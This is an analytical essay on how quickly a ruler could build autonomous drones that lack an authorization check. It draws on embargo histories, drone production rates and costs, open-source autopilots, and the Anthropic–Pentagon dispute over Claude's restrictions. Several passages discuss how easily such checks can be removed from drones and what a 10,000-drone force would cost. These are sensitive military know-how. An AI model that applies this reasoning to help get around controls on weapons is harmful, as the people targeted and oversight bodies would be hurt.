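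A lock takes longer to remove than a directive. If a president cancelled the order on nuclear locks, the locked weapons would stay locked until technicians altered them or a factory replaced them. A defence secretary who cancelled Directive 3000.09 would immediately change the rules for every autonomous weapon, including those already in depots. The defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of a change to the directive, so the new rule could be in force for a month before Congress learned of it.

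## How long did states take to build their own weapons after foreign suppliers cut them off?

A ruler who has cancelled every rule about autonomous weapons still has to build some without the authorization check. Nobody is known to have built a weapon to escape such a check, so the best evidence on the build time, *B*, comes from arms embargoes. A government whose supplier stops deliveries has a strong reason to make a substitute at home, and historians can usually date both the cut-off and the substitute's arrival.

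These times don't match *B* exactly, because most of the dates below mark the first deliveries, when the new force was still small. Several governments also expected the embargo and started work early, so the time since the cut-off understates how long the work took.

| What the state lost | Substitute and date of service | Time | Foreign help | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel: French Mirage 5 fighters, June 1967 | Nesher, May 1971 | 3 years 11 months | French drawings and tools | Close copy, successful in the 1973 war |
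| Israel: the same fighters | Kfir, April 1975 | 7 years 10 months | French airframe design, American engine | Better than the Mirage, soon behind the American F-15 |
| Israel: British Chieftain tanks, 1969 | Merkava, 1979 | About 10 years | Imported or licensed engines | Became Israel's main tank |
| South Africa: foreign artillery, 1977 | G5 howitzer, 1983 to 1986 | 6 to 9 years | Guns from a North American company as models | Longer range than NATO's guns |
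| South Africa: foreign fighters, 1977 | Cheetah, about 1986 | About 9 years | French aircraft already owned, Israeli help | A modernised old fighter |
| South Africa: foreign attack helicopters, 1977 | Rooivalk, about 1999 | About 22 years | French engine technology | Capable, but only a dozen in service |
| Iran: American aircraft and spare parts, 1979 | Surveillance drones, mid-1980s; Shahed-type attack drones, 2019 | 5 or more years; 40 years | A copied German engine | Cheap and effective, but no replacement for a fighter |
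| India: Russian rocket-engine technology, October 1993 | Indian engine, January 2014 | 20 years 3 months | Seven finished Russian engines | Worked, but too weak for heavy satellites |
| Turkey: Canadian drone cameras, October 2020 | Aselsan camera, tested November 2020; service date unclear | 1 month to a test | Little needed, as work was well advanced | Guided a missile in the test |
| Russia: no cut-off; licence deal with Iran, November 2022 | Geran-2 drone, April 2023 | 5 months; 21 months to reach 6,000 | Iranian kits and training, Chinese parts | Equal to the original, later improved |

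The dates for the Cheetah, the Rooivalk and the Turkish test are the ones commonly given, and the evidence for them is weaker than for the other dates.

### Copying a fighter and designing one

Israel ordered 50 Mirage 5 fighters in April 1966, according to *Mirage 5*, a history by the manufacturer, Dassault Aviation. President Charles de Gaulle announced an arms embargo three days before the Six-Day War of June 1967. France imposed a second embargo on 3 January 1969, after an Israeli raid on Beirut airport, according to The Jerusalem Post. The 50 aircraft went to the French air force instead.

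Israel Aircraft Industries, a state-owned company, then built the same plane and called it the Nesher. It first flew on 21 March 1971 and reached the air force that May, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *IAF Aircraft Inventory*. Delivery came 28 months after the second embargo. The company had made 61 by 1974. In the 1973 war, one squadron scored 59 victories and lost four planes.

Accounts differ on how Israel got the drawings. JISS, a research institute in Jerusalem, writes that Dassault and its engine supplier licensed production as compensation for the lost order. The Jewish Virtual Library says Israel acquired the airframe plans privately from Dassault and obtained the engine plans through espionage. Smithsonian magazine's *The Lion That Never Roared* mentions licensed tools and jigs (frames that hold parts in place during assembly) as well as blueprints. In all three accounts,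 Israel was copying an aircraft that others had already designed and flown.

Israel also had an industry that could copy it. *Israel's Defense Industry*, a 1991 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes Israel in 1967 as already able to maintain, refit and build weapons under licence. After the embargo, the government increased research and development spending by 300 per cent in five years, and the number of defence workers almost doubled.

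The Kfir, which combined a reworked Mirage airframe with an American engine, took almost twice as long as the Nesher. JISS dates its arrival to 1974, but the Federation of American Scientists gives 1975, and Militär Aktuell's *Israel* gives April 1975. The United States began supplying the F-15 in 1976, so the Kfir was Israel's leading fighter only briefly.

The company also tried to design a fighter from scratch but never delivered one. A small team began sketching the Arieh in late 1974, though its leader, Ovadia Harari, later told Smithsonian magazine, "We didn't have the knowledge." The project became the Lavi in 1980, a prototype flew in 1986, and the government cancelled it the next year because it cost too much. Politics contributed to the cancellation. JISS describes a Pentagon official presenting the Israeli cabinet with alarming cost projections, partly because the Pentagon didn't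 want a competitor for American fighters. Even without that pressure, the air force would have waited well over a decade for its first Lavi.

### Fourteen years of warning

South Africa had much longer to prepare. The UN arms embargo was voluntary from 1963 and became mandatory in 1977. The CIA's *South Africa*, a declassified assessment, reports that the government had invested heavily in arms manufacturing since the mid-1960s, when it realised that an embargo was likely. It focused on acquiring technology and production methods instead of finished weapons, which reduced the effect of later embargoes.

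South Africa's state arms company, Armscor, began developing the G5 howitzer in 1977 to replace guns the army had used since the Second World War, according to the Ditsong National Museum of Military History's *The 155 mm G5 South African towed gun howitzer since 1986*. The museum dates the G5 from 1986, but according to other accounts, the army received its first ones in about 1983. The embargo forced Armscor to work secretly, according to the South African Military History Society. Armscor still got foreign help from the Space Research Corporation, run by the gun designer Gerald Bull, which made two guns in 1979 that served as models for production. Bull went to prison for breaking the embargo.

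South Africa made its new fighter, the Cheetah, by rebuilding the Mirage IIIs it already owned. The cancellation of Israel's Lavi fighter may have helped by freeing skilled workers, whose expertise could reach South Africa despite the embargo on aircraft. In a memorandum, the CIA (1987) expected up to 3,000 skilled Israeli aircraft workers to be laid off, and suggested that some might be considering offers to help South Africa modify its Mirages.

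The Rooivalk attack helicopter was closer to a new design, though it borrowed French technology. It first flew in 1990 and reached the air force around 1999, about 22 years after the UN embargo began and five years after it ended. South Africa took this long even though it was able to build nuclear devices in secret.

### Why engines take longest

Israel's engineers learned to build airframes, radars and missiles, but the Office of Technology Assessment found that all the engines in Israel's major weapons were either imported, mainly from the United States, or built locally under licence. Israel was able to build the Kfir fighter largely because it had access to foreign engine designs.

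India did have to develop the engine itself. It wanted a cryogenic rocket engine, which burns fuel and oxidiser kept liquid at very low temperatures, to put heavy satellites into orbit. The project was civilian, but the United States objected that the technology could also help to build missiles. In May 1992 it put two-year sanctions on the Indian space agency, ISRO, and its Russian supplier, Glavkosmos, according to a record kept by FAS. Russia suspended the contract in October 1993, according to an ISRO annual report cited in The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026). FlightGlobal reported that Russia later agreed to sell seven finished engines without the know-how to make them.

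ISRO already had some experience. A study team had recommended a design in the early 1980s, and money for a laboratory and a small test engine came in 1986, according to Frontline. The government told the Lok Sabha, India's lower house, that development of the full engine began in 1994 but that its flight on 15 April 2010 failed. The engine first worked in flight on 5 January 2014, when it helped put a 1,982 kg satellite into orbit, according to a ministerial answer to the Parliament of India (2014).

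India probably took twenty years partly because it wasn't in a hurry and partly because the engine was difficult to build. According to The Space Review, ISRO planned to fly its rocket on Russian engines while it developed its own, so the satellites didn't have to wait for the Indian engine. A ruler who wanted an unchecked force would be in more of a hurry. But India needed two decades even with finished Russian engines to examine. Ghoshal notes in *India's GSLV Mark III* that the rocket was still not powerful enough for larger satellites.

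Iran got around the problem by building drones, which needed much smaller engines. Rubin's *A Short History of the Iranian Drone Program* (2020) describes how, after the 1979 revolution, Iran could no longer buy spare parts for the American jets, tanks and helicopters the shah had bought. According to state media cited in The New Arab's *How Iran launched and expanded its drone program*, Revolutionary Guards commanders decided in 1984 to build a drone because they could no longer use American RF-4 jets for surveillance. Iran flew its first drones during the war with Iraq, which ended in 1988.

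Iran never managed the same with fighters. Arab News' *How Iranian drones went into action from Yemen to Ukraine to Israel* says that sanctions effectively crippled Iran's ability to develop sophisticated military aircraft. The Shahed-136, the attack drone that became famous in Ukraine, flies on a 50-horsepower piston engine that an Iranian company copied from a German one, according to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*. The first attacks with drones of this type came in 2019, forty years after the revolution. Iran spent most of those years on other drones, so the Shahed-136 itself did not take forty years to build. By the end of that period, Iran had designs it could sell to a customer that needed drones quickly.

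### Drones and their parts

That customer was Russia, which received its first Iranian drones in August 2022 and used them against Ukraine the following month. Russia needed more drones than it could import, although Iran hadn't cut it off. In about November, Russian officials went to Iran to settle a $1.75 billion deal to make the drones at Yelabuga, about 1,100 kilometres east of the Ukrainian border.

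On 5 January 2023 an Iranian delegation visited an "empty site" in Yelabuga, according to press reports examined by Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2023) in *Is Iran Contributing to Russian Drone Manufacturing in Yelabuga*. Bermudez, Cha and Jun (2026), in *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory*, found from satellite images that the site was not quite empty, as Russia took over two large buildings already under construction. The plant began supplying the army in April, at first by reassembling drones that Iran had sent in pieces. By August it was making only the bodies, and probably no more than 300 of those, according to The War Zone's *Our First Look Inside Russia's Shahed-136 Attack Drone Factory*.

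After that, output rose quickly. *Alabuga's Production Rate of Shahed 136 Drones* (Albright, Anokhin and Faragasso, 2024) estimates that the plant supplied its 6,000th drone by the end of August 2024, a year ahead of schedule. The estimate uses Ukrainian counts of drones launched, which may include some decoys, so the true date could be a little later. Even so, Russia went from a nearly empty site to thousands of long-range drones in about 20 months. Israel took longer to get its first Nesher, although it already had an aircraft industry.

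Russia had a lot of help. Bermudez and colleagues list Iranian advisers, training, production equipment and a first supply of components. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia is committed to advancing drone technology* says that Russian drone makers still depended on imported electronics and engines for which they had no domestic alternative. *Shaheds, Dollars, and Beijing*, by frontelligence, finds that China has since become the main outside supplier. So the 20 months measure how long it takes to set up a factory when others provide the design and the difficult parts.

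A second Russian programme had less help from Iran. In late 2022, a group of companies led by the state arms firm Almaz-Antey began work on the Garpiya, a similar drone that the Estonian service thinks they very likely reverse-engineered from the Shahed. CSIS reports that a plant in Izhevsk began operating in 2023. Its engineers replaced the Iranian engine, satellite receiver, flight controller and warhead, and changed the airframe material. Copying the drone and replacing most of its internal parts seems to have taken about a year.

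Individual parts changed much faster. Between January and June 2025, Russian engineers fitted three successive Chinese antenna designs to the drones to cope with Ukrainian jamming. One drone that Ukraine shot down on 15 October 2025 carried a satellite receiver installed on 8 October, so the drone had gone from the factory to the front within a week. According to CSIS, it takes weeks to go from an operator's request to a change in the drone.

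The quick changes, such as a new antenna, all worked with the original airframe. Fitting a jet engine was a different kind of job, even for Russia's experienced drone makers, because the airframe wasn't strong enough for the higher speed and engineers had to design a new one. Russia cut production while it reorganised its factories. By August 2026 it was making about 3,000 of the new Geran-4 and Geran-5 models a month, according to *Russia builds 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4 drones a month to outrun Ukraine's interceptors* (Aris, 2026).

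Turkey lost access to a single part, the Canadian WESCAM MX-15D camera that its best-known armed drone, the Bayraktar TB2, used to find targets, according to Overt Defense's *Canada Suspends Electro-Optical Sensor Export Licenses To Turkey* (2020). Canada suspended the export permits on 5 October 2020, after reports that Azerbaijan was using the technology in Nagorno-Karabakh. It cancelled them the following April, after a review found credible evidence of this, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Statement from Minister Garneau to announce the cancellation of export permits* (2021).

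On the day of the suspension, Turkey's head of arms procurement posted photographs of recent work by the Turkish company Aselsan, Daily Sabah (2020) reported. By most accounts, a TB2 test-fired a missile using an Aselsan camera about a month later. Aselsan had been working on the camera for years. Turkey had also had a warning, because Canada stopped issuing new permits in October 2019 while letting companies use existing ones, according to a later review by Global Affairs Canada. The case shows how quickly a state can replace a part when the substitute is nearly ready, but it is little evidence of how long a substitute takes to develop.

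In these cases, designing a major weapon or a difficult engine took ten to twenty years or more, when it succeeded at all. Copying a fighter from its drawings took two to four years. Copying a drone and producing the first thousands took one or two years, and swapping a part took weeks if a substitute existed. The drone cases are also the newer ones, so some of the difference may come from better tools and a worldwide market in cheap electronics.

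### A ruler who already has the factory

Embargoed states were short of know-how, but a ruler rebuilding an arsenal at home may already have the drawings, machine tools, test range and people used to make the weapons that have the authorization check. The ruler also wants nearly the same weapon, without the check. That task is much closer to the Russian engineers changing an antenna than to the Israelis starting on the Arieh, so opponents may not have the decade to organise that they would have if the ruler had to develop a new weapon as Israel developed the Lavi.

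Leaving out the check may be even easier than replacing the antenna, because the check doesn't need a working substitute. If the check is software that looks for three valid signatures, the engineers might need a few days to write a version without it and a few weeks to test it. If the designers have built the check into the flight controller, the ruler needs a new flight controller. That is harder, but the Izhevsk engineers replaced theirs, along with most of the drone, in about a year. Integrating the check more tightly into the weapon could therefore delay the ruler by months, though probably not years.

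This objection seems right to me about design, but the ruler still needs enough drones, and that depends on how fast the factory can make them.

 

The ruler of the invented country has 2,000 drones with the authorization check and wants 3,000 without it. If the country's factory took four years to build the original 2,000, it made about 42 a month. At that rate, the new drones would take six years, however quickly engineers removed the signature module. At 444 a month, the average that Albright and colleagues estimate for Yelabuga in the first eight months of 2024, they would take just under seven months. At the 5,500 a month that Bermudez and colleagues cite for early 2026, they would take about two and a half weeks.

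Those Russian rates come from a country at war, and a Geran, which flies into a target hundreds of kilometres away, couldn't control a street. But at those rates, *B* could range from weeks to years for the same design. If removing the check took a month and building the drones took seven, *B* would be eight months, too short for the opponents in the earlier example. A ruler with the slow factory would have to enlarge it first. At Yelabuga, that meant expanding from two unfinished buildings to a complex of up to 116, with housing for about 20,000 workers.

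The embargo cases may also make rebuilding look easier than it would be for a ruler with opponents at home. Israel could put so much money and so many people into its arms industry because most of the country wanted the weapons. A ruler who has to hide a programme's purpose can't ask for that kind of effort, but might get it by presenting the new drones as ordinary defence equipment.

The head start also doesn't last forever. Golan (2016) notes that the Lavi's chief engineer and another leading designer had retired, and argues that Israel would have to relearn much of what they knew if it ever developed another fighter. If the invented country closed its production line fifteen years ago, its ruler may have the drawings but few people who remember how to use them. A country that continuously makes drones keeps those skills, which are just as useful for building drones without the authorization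 check.

Peacetime rules can slow even a small change. CSIS notes that American manufacturers need formal approval to modify a weapon already in service, and that the military treats commercial parts as a risk to manage. As a result, the manufacturers can't change a drone in days or weeks as Russian factories do. Such rules would delay a ruler who followed them and leave a written record. A ruler in a hurry could try to waive them and would have a respectable reason, since CSIS itself describes the United States as not currently set up to match the Russian pace.

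The ruler's fastest option may be to wait for a replacement that is already on order. If the ministry plans to retire the 2,000 drones next year and the factory is preparing their successors, the ruler only has to drop the authorization check from the specification. The new drones would arrive on the planned date, from a factory that parliament has already paid for.

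## How far have commercial drones and open-source software cut the cost?

A ruler with a slow arms factory, or none, could start from civilian goods. The most common armed drone in Ukraine is the first-person-view drone, or FPV, a small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching its camera feed. Just Security puts its price at $300 to $400, and nearly everything in it has a civilian use.

### What is inside

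An FPV drone has a light airframe, propellers driven by electric motors, a battery and a camera. Its flight controller, a small circuit board, keeps it steady by adjusting the motors. A drone with some autonomy also carries a more powerful computer to analyse the camera's images. Both the flight controller and the computer need software. Hobbyists and film crews buy most of these parts. The explosive charge and its trigger are the military parts, and a ruler who commands an army already has explosives.

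Russia's Molniya, a fixed-wing drone that volunteers first built in garages, uses foam and plywood and originally cost about $300, according to Bondar's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026). Bondar counts 705 processors, memory chips and sensors in Russian drones. More than half came from American companies, and most were commercial electronics that sanctions had failed to keep out. Many motors and batteries come from China, which may give Beijing leverage over buyers.

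A guidance computer adds little to the price of a drone. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes a module with a camera, a computer and guidance software for $50 to $100, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. That is between an eighth and a third of the price of a basic first-person-view (FPV) drone. Ukrainska Pravda's *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (2025) gives a price of 18,500 hryvnias for a drone with the module installed. The article converts this to $382, but the exchange rate it uses for another sum gives about $450. A newer Ukrainian model in the $500 class has similar guidance and reportedly hit a target 110 km away, according to *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500* (Amir, 2026).

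Even with good optics and a satellite link, a Molniya drone costs about $5,000. The Lancet, a purpose-built Russian weapon that Bondar considers similarly capable, costs about $50,000 by common estimates. In September 2025, Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of the newer Molniyas and 400 Lancets.

### Autopilots that anyone can download

The software that flies the drone is often free. ArduPilot is an open-source autopilot whose code anyone may read, copy and change. Hobbyists started it nearly 20 years ago, and it can steer a craft along a planned route and send back data during the flight. Ukraine's security service used it in Operation Spiderweb, the 2025 attack on Russian bomber bases, according to 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software*. CSIS describes a Ukrainian firm that builds on ArduPilot so that a drone can continue its mission without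 a radio link. The firm needs several weeks to a month to fit its targeting kit to a new model of drone.

The Linux Foundation lists 13 open-source autopilot projects with 35,461 contributors, and values their software at $886 million. According to the Dronecode Foundation, PX4, the most valuable of these projects, ran on more than 110 kinds of circuit board by the end of 2025, including 21 that 14 manufacturers added that year. A ruler's engineers can therefore start with years of other people's work and a wide choice of hardware.

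An ArduPilot developer wrote in the forum thread *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?* that the team had voted some years earlier to keep the project out of weapons. The vote could bind only the developers, and armies already had the code by then.

Starting from an open-source autopilot also makes omission easy, because the code has no signature requirement to begin with.

Adding a simple lock is easy too. The VGI-9, one of the most widely used Ukrainian guidance systems, needs a PIN before each mission, so an enemy who captures the drone can't use its targeting. Like the code locks on American nuclear weapons, the PIN protects the owner against outsiders. A requirement for three signatures would be more complicated, but saving money would be a weak excuse for a ministry to leave it out of a new drone.

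### Three million a year

Just Security reports that Ukraine made between 3,000 and 5,000 first-person-view (FPV) drones in 2022 and about 3 million in 2025. Its total drone output rose from 800,000 in 2023 to 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, and it plans to make 7 million in 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*.

More than 160 Ukrainian companies make first-person-view (FPV) drones, and the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine puts their combined capacity above 8 million a year. Actual output is lower because the government can't afford to buy everything the factories could make. Grey Dynamics' *Ukraine's Drone Economy* reports that Ukrainian drone makers ran at 37 per cent of capacity in 2024. But the number of makers shows how easily a newcomer can enter the business. The Warsaw research centre OSW (2025) counts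 41 new aerospace companies in Ukraine in 2022 and 183 in 2024.

Russia plans to make 7.3 million first-person-view (FPV) drones in 2026, according to Ukrainian military intelligence cited in *Russia deploying additional forces to counter Ukrainian UAVs* (Romanenko, 2026). The Ukrainian General Staff says this is 3 million more than the year before, in a statement carried by RBC-Ukraine, which implies about 4 million in 2025. Ukraine has reasons to exaggerate its enemy's plans, but Russia's own statistics office recorded a 117 per cent rise in drone production in the year to April 2026, according to *Russia sharply increases drone production* (Ukrainian News).

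At its 2025 rate, Ukraine could make 10,000 FPVs in about 29 hours. The United States, which makes about 100,000 combat drones a year, would need five weeks. A country with almost no industry at the start would take longer, but the hypothetical ruler who wants 3,000 drones without an authorization check needs only about as many as Ukraine made in 2022. Whether FPVs would suit that ruler's purpose depends on how much they can do without a pilot.

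### Which kinds of autonomy are cheap

The $50 module locks on to a target that a person has already chosen. DroneXL (2026) reported in July that the operator of the current version can pick a target up to 1,000 metres away, including a vehicle moving at 80 km/h, and that the drone then flies the rest of the way even if jamming cuts the radio link. Every mass-produced Molniya has a simpler form of lock-on, which follows a moving, high-contrast shape without recognising what it is.

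Soldiers and manufacturers told CSIS that lock-on raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, gave Schneider similar figures in *AGI and the Future of Warfare*. At the midpoints of those ranges, 15 and 75 per cent, a $400 drone without lock-on costs about $2,700 per hit, and a $450 drone with it costs $600.

These success rates come from interviews, and some of the evidence is thin. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reports that the first ten test launches with The Fourth Law's module all hit, but a drone that hits three times out of four would do the same in about one of every 18 such tests. *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone* (Smith, 2026) reports that the makers of another drone with the module claim only that it is two to four times as effective, though even a doubling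 would be worth $50.

A cheap drone that only locks on to a target is not an autonomous weapon as defined here, because a person still selects the target and can refuse to. But lock-on weakens that check. Learning to use it takes between half an hour and a day, so a ruler can choose pilots for loyalty and worry less about skill. The ruler may also need fewer pilots, since CSIS reports that one or two guided drones can do what used to take eight or nine.

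Finding targets without a person is harder, and Russia's V2U is the best-known attempt. Bondar reports that the drone searches for vehicles, buildings and people with its camera and chooses what to attack. In May 2025 seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. Ukrainian specialists found mobile-network modems in the V2Us they recovered that June and July, so a person may have had some part in the May attack. Those they recovered in October and November had no modem or other link an operator could have used to steer them.

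Bondar concluded in April 2026 that Russia had probably fielded a fully autonomous drone. The later CSIS paper, which Bondar co-wrote, says that nobody has fielded one. The difference may be partly one of definition, because the later paper describes a drone that takes a goal and works out the route, the target and the method. If Bondar's description of the V2U is right, it meets the lower standard used here for an autonomous weapon. The V2U has Chinese motors and a commercial Nvidia computer, so this kind of autonomy doesn't seem to need special military parts.

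Coordination among many drones is less advanced. V2Us fly in groups of six or seven, and Bondar infers that they keep one another in sight, perhaps using markings on their wings. The Russian company Kronshtadt has promoted much more ambitious swarms since 2021, but Bondar found no confirmed use of them in combat. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that 10,000 drones finding targets separately are very different from 10,000 working together. Armies may not always want drones to work together, since drones that communicate with one another give the enemy a signal to jam, as Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, pointed out to Schneider.

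Policing a city is a different task, and neither Russia nor Ukraine has shown a drone that can tell protesters from passers-by, let alone arrest them. CSIS found that the towns of eastern Ukraine confuse both advanced sensors and trained operators. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI targeting can fail abruptly in surroundings unlike its training data, and that an armed border patrol might mistake warning shots for an attack. A system trained on tanks in fields would be unreliable at picking targets in a crowd that includes off-duty police and the ruler's own supporters.

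Remote-controlled ground robots can already do some of a soldier's work. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones, without infantry. The Decoder reports that Ukrainian forces have captured a position this way. But people steered the robots in the 2024 attack and could have chosen to stop.

The ruler may not need to keep order. A drone that attacks any group of people in a square can frighten a city without telling them apart, and the V2U may be close to doing that. The difficulty of policing protects the public mainly from rulers who want a capital city that still functions afterwards, or who need to spare their own supporters.

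### The price of 10,000

Suppose a mid-sized army has an annual budget of $5 billion, and its ruler wants to stock 10,000 FPV drones with lock-on guidance. The drone price is close to the Ukrainian price, and the other figures are assumptions.

| Item | Allowance | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| First 10,000 drones | $500 each | $5 million |
| Losses, training and outdated models | 20,000 more drones | $10 million |
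| Explosive charges | $200 for each of the 30,000 drones | $6 million |
| Crews | 500 crews of five, at $40,000 a person | $100 million |
| Bases | 20 sites with vehicles and control stations, at $3 million each | $60 million |
| Repair and redesign | 200 technicians at $70,000, plus $5 million for parts | $19 million |
| Total | | $200 million |

The 10,000 drones cost 0.1 per cent of the army's budget, and the whole force costs 4 per cent. The total would rise only to $215 million if drones cost twice as much, but it would double if the ruler needed three times as many crews.

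A parliament that tried to stop a rebuild by refusing the money would struggle to block the $5 million in the first line of the table, which a ministry could probably take from a training budget. It would be more likely to notice the other $195 million, about half of which is wages.

Those wages can keep only about 500 drones in the air at a time, because each of the 500 crews has one pilot. CSIS considers three to six people per drone typical, so the ruler would need 30,000 to 60,000 people to fly all 10,000 drones together. Horowitz imagined a future in which one person oversees perhaps 50 drones. At that ratio, 200 people would be enough, and their pay would come to $8 million. The ruler would save $92 million, but would probably care more about having 2,300 fewer people who might refuse.

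### "The easy part"

CSIS says of the American military's drone programmes that "buying drones is the easy part", and drones also appear to be a small share of Ukraine's defence costs. The 7 million drones planned for 2026 would cost $3.5 billion at $500 each, though that price is too low for the larger types. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Produce Over 7 Million Drones in 2026* reports that Ukraine says it needs $120 billion for its defence that year.

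Drones require people as well as money. Ukraine's commander-in-chief said Russia's separate drone forces had 80,000 members and were planned to reach 165,500 in 2026, according to Ukrinform's *Syrskyi*. Ukraine has to keep track of about 400 types of drone, according to CSIS. The ruler's stock of 10,000 is also small for a war. OSW estimates that one Ukrainian brigade needs about 2,500 FPVs a month, so the stock would last that brigade four months.

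Enemy countermeasures may soon defeat a drone that worked when it was bought. The American company Skydio designed its X2 drone around US military requirements from the early 2010s, when jamming was a minor concern. Russian jammers defeated it in Ukraine in 2022, and Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times over the next two years while they developed a replacement. The cheapest FPVs are also vulnerable because they send an unencrypted analogue signal, which one manufacturer told Janes is very easy to jam. Recognition software becomes less reliable as the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys, so engineers have to retrain it on new pictures.

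This is a strong objection to the idea that a ruler could buy an army online, but it applies best to a war against an enemy that jams and adapts. Demonstrators in a square don't have jammers and can't develop new countermeasures every few weeks. Soldiers guarding a parliament might have jammers, but the portable ones CSIS describes protect a circle of only 200 to 300 metres, and a drone can now lock on from 1,000 metres, well outside that circle.

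Even without an authorization check, a ruler who wants to use 10,000 cheap drones at home still needs hundreds of pilots willing to target their fellow citizens. That will remain true until drones that choose their own targets are reliable enough for domestic use.

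## Can suppliers outside the ruler's reach still refuse?

The motors in the ruler's 3,000 cheap drones probably come from China and the processors from Taiwan, and the software that plans their missions might run on a model owned by a company in San Francisco. A ruler commands the ministry that places the orders but doesn't always control the firms that fill them. If enough of those firms refused, the ruler couldn't build the drones, even with the money and the drawings.

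### Parts from China

Chinese factories make most of the world's small drone motors and lithium batteries, and about nine-tenths of the strong magnets used in the motors. A single company's refusal to sell has little effect, because there are many sellers and one company's motor will often fit a frame built for another's. But the Chinese government can try to block sales by all of them at once.

Beijing has tried to some extent to restrict supply. From September 2023, exporters needed a licence for long-range drones and for certain engines, infrared cameras and radios. A year later, Beijing tightened the rules on sensors and banned the export of any civilian drone meant for military use.

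The limits most hurt buyers with only one source. In October 2024 China sanctioned the American company Skydio, which had sold drones to Taiwan, and cut it off from its only battery supplier. Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, told customers that each drone would come with a single battery and that new suppliers would not be ready until spring.

Ukraine had more sources. President Zelensky complained in May 2025 that China had stopped selling Mavic camera drones to Ukraine while still selling them to Russia. Yet Ukraine's drone output grew at least fivefold between 2023, when China's limits began, and 2025. It might have grown faster without the limits, but Ukrainian factories were clearly still getting parts. They were also learning to make their own. In March 2025 the company Vyriy delivered 1,000 FPV drones that it said contained only Ukrainian components.

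Russia seems to have suffered least. European security officials said in 2025 that Chinese engines for its Garpiya drone had reached the factory with paperwork that described them as refrigeration units.

A ruler who wants 3,000 drones is also a very small customer. The drones need four motors each, or 12,000 in total, which weigh about half a tonne and would fit in a van. The FPVs that Ukraine made in 2025 needed about 12 million. An embargo that stopped 99 per cent of a trade that size would cripple a wartime army, but the remaining 1 per cent would be 120,000 motors, ten times what the ruler needs. The ruler could also buy the parts years ahead, though stored batteries slowly lose capacity.

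Ordinary cameras are as easy to find as motors. Fewer companies make the stabilised cameras that larger drones use to aim missiles, but Turkey was testing a substitute within about a month of Canada suspending exports of them.

### Chips and satellite links

As the American chips in Russian drones suggest, sanctions do little to keep out the small computers that a drone needs to recognise targets.

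The chips that train and run large AI models have far fewer suppliers. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the best ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the machines that print their finest circuits. But the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024 despite American export controls. A chip also keeps working for years after its maker stops selling to the owner. In any case, 3,000 drones with lock-on guidance don't require a large model, so a ruler doesn't need these chips to use them.

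Satellite links are different because nobody can stockpile a service. SpaceX's Starlink has few rivals, and the company can decide which terminals connect, even after they have been smuggled in. Russian troops in Ukraine used smuggled terminals until February 2026, when SpaceX restricted service there to registered terminals and many Russian units lost their connection.

But a ruler at home needs Starlink less than an army in the field does. The capital already has mobile phone networks, which the ruler's government licenses, and some of Russia's V2U drones have carried modems for such networks.

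### The two uses Anthropic refused

The clearest test of a supplier's refusal so far is the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reports that the Pentagon hired Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. Claude was the first of their models cleared for classified work, according to WBUR's *Why the Pentagon wants AI without guardrails*.

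Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He also worried about a large army of drones with no human soldiers to decide whom to shoot, and so no human veto.

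The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the restrictions and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. It also could not alter or shut down a copy of the model after delivering it. Forethought considers companies badly placed to police governments, partly because contracts often forbid them to keep any data.

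*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (Axios, 2026) quotes an official who said a break would require "an orderly replacement". On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had "many other vendors" and would never give any of them "any veto power" over it. He gave the company three days to give in. Otherwise, he would either declare it a risk to national security or invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

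Anthropic did not give in. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth ordered military contractors to end all business with the company and had it designated a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. Other firms quickly complied. Ten defence start-ups backed by one investor, J2 Ventures, began replacing Claude in their military work, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

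### Replacing Claude

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. The contract allows "all lawful purposes", the wording that Anthropic had refused. But according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, its models run only in the cloud, behind safety software that OpenAI operates, and not on "edge devices", which would include a drone's own computer. Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff. Still, OpenAI can in principle see a forbidden use and cut it off, which Anthropic could not do with the copies it had handed over.

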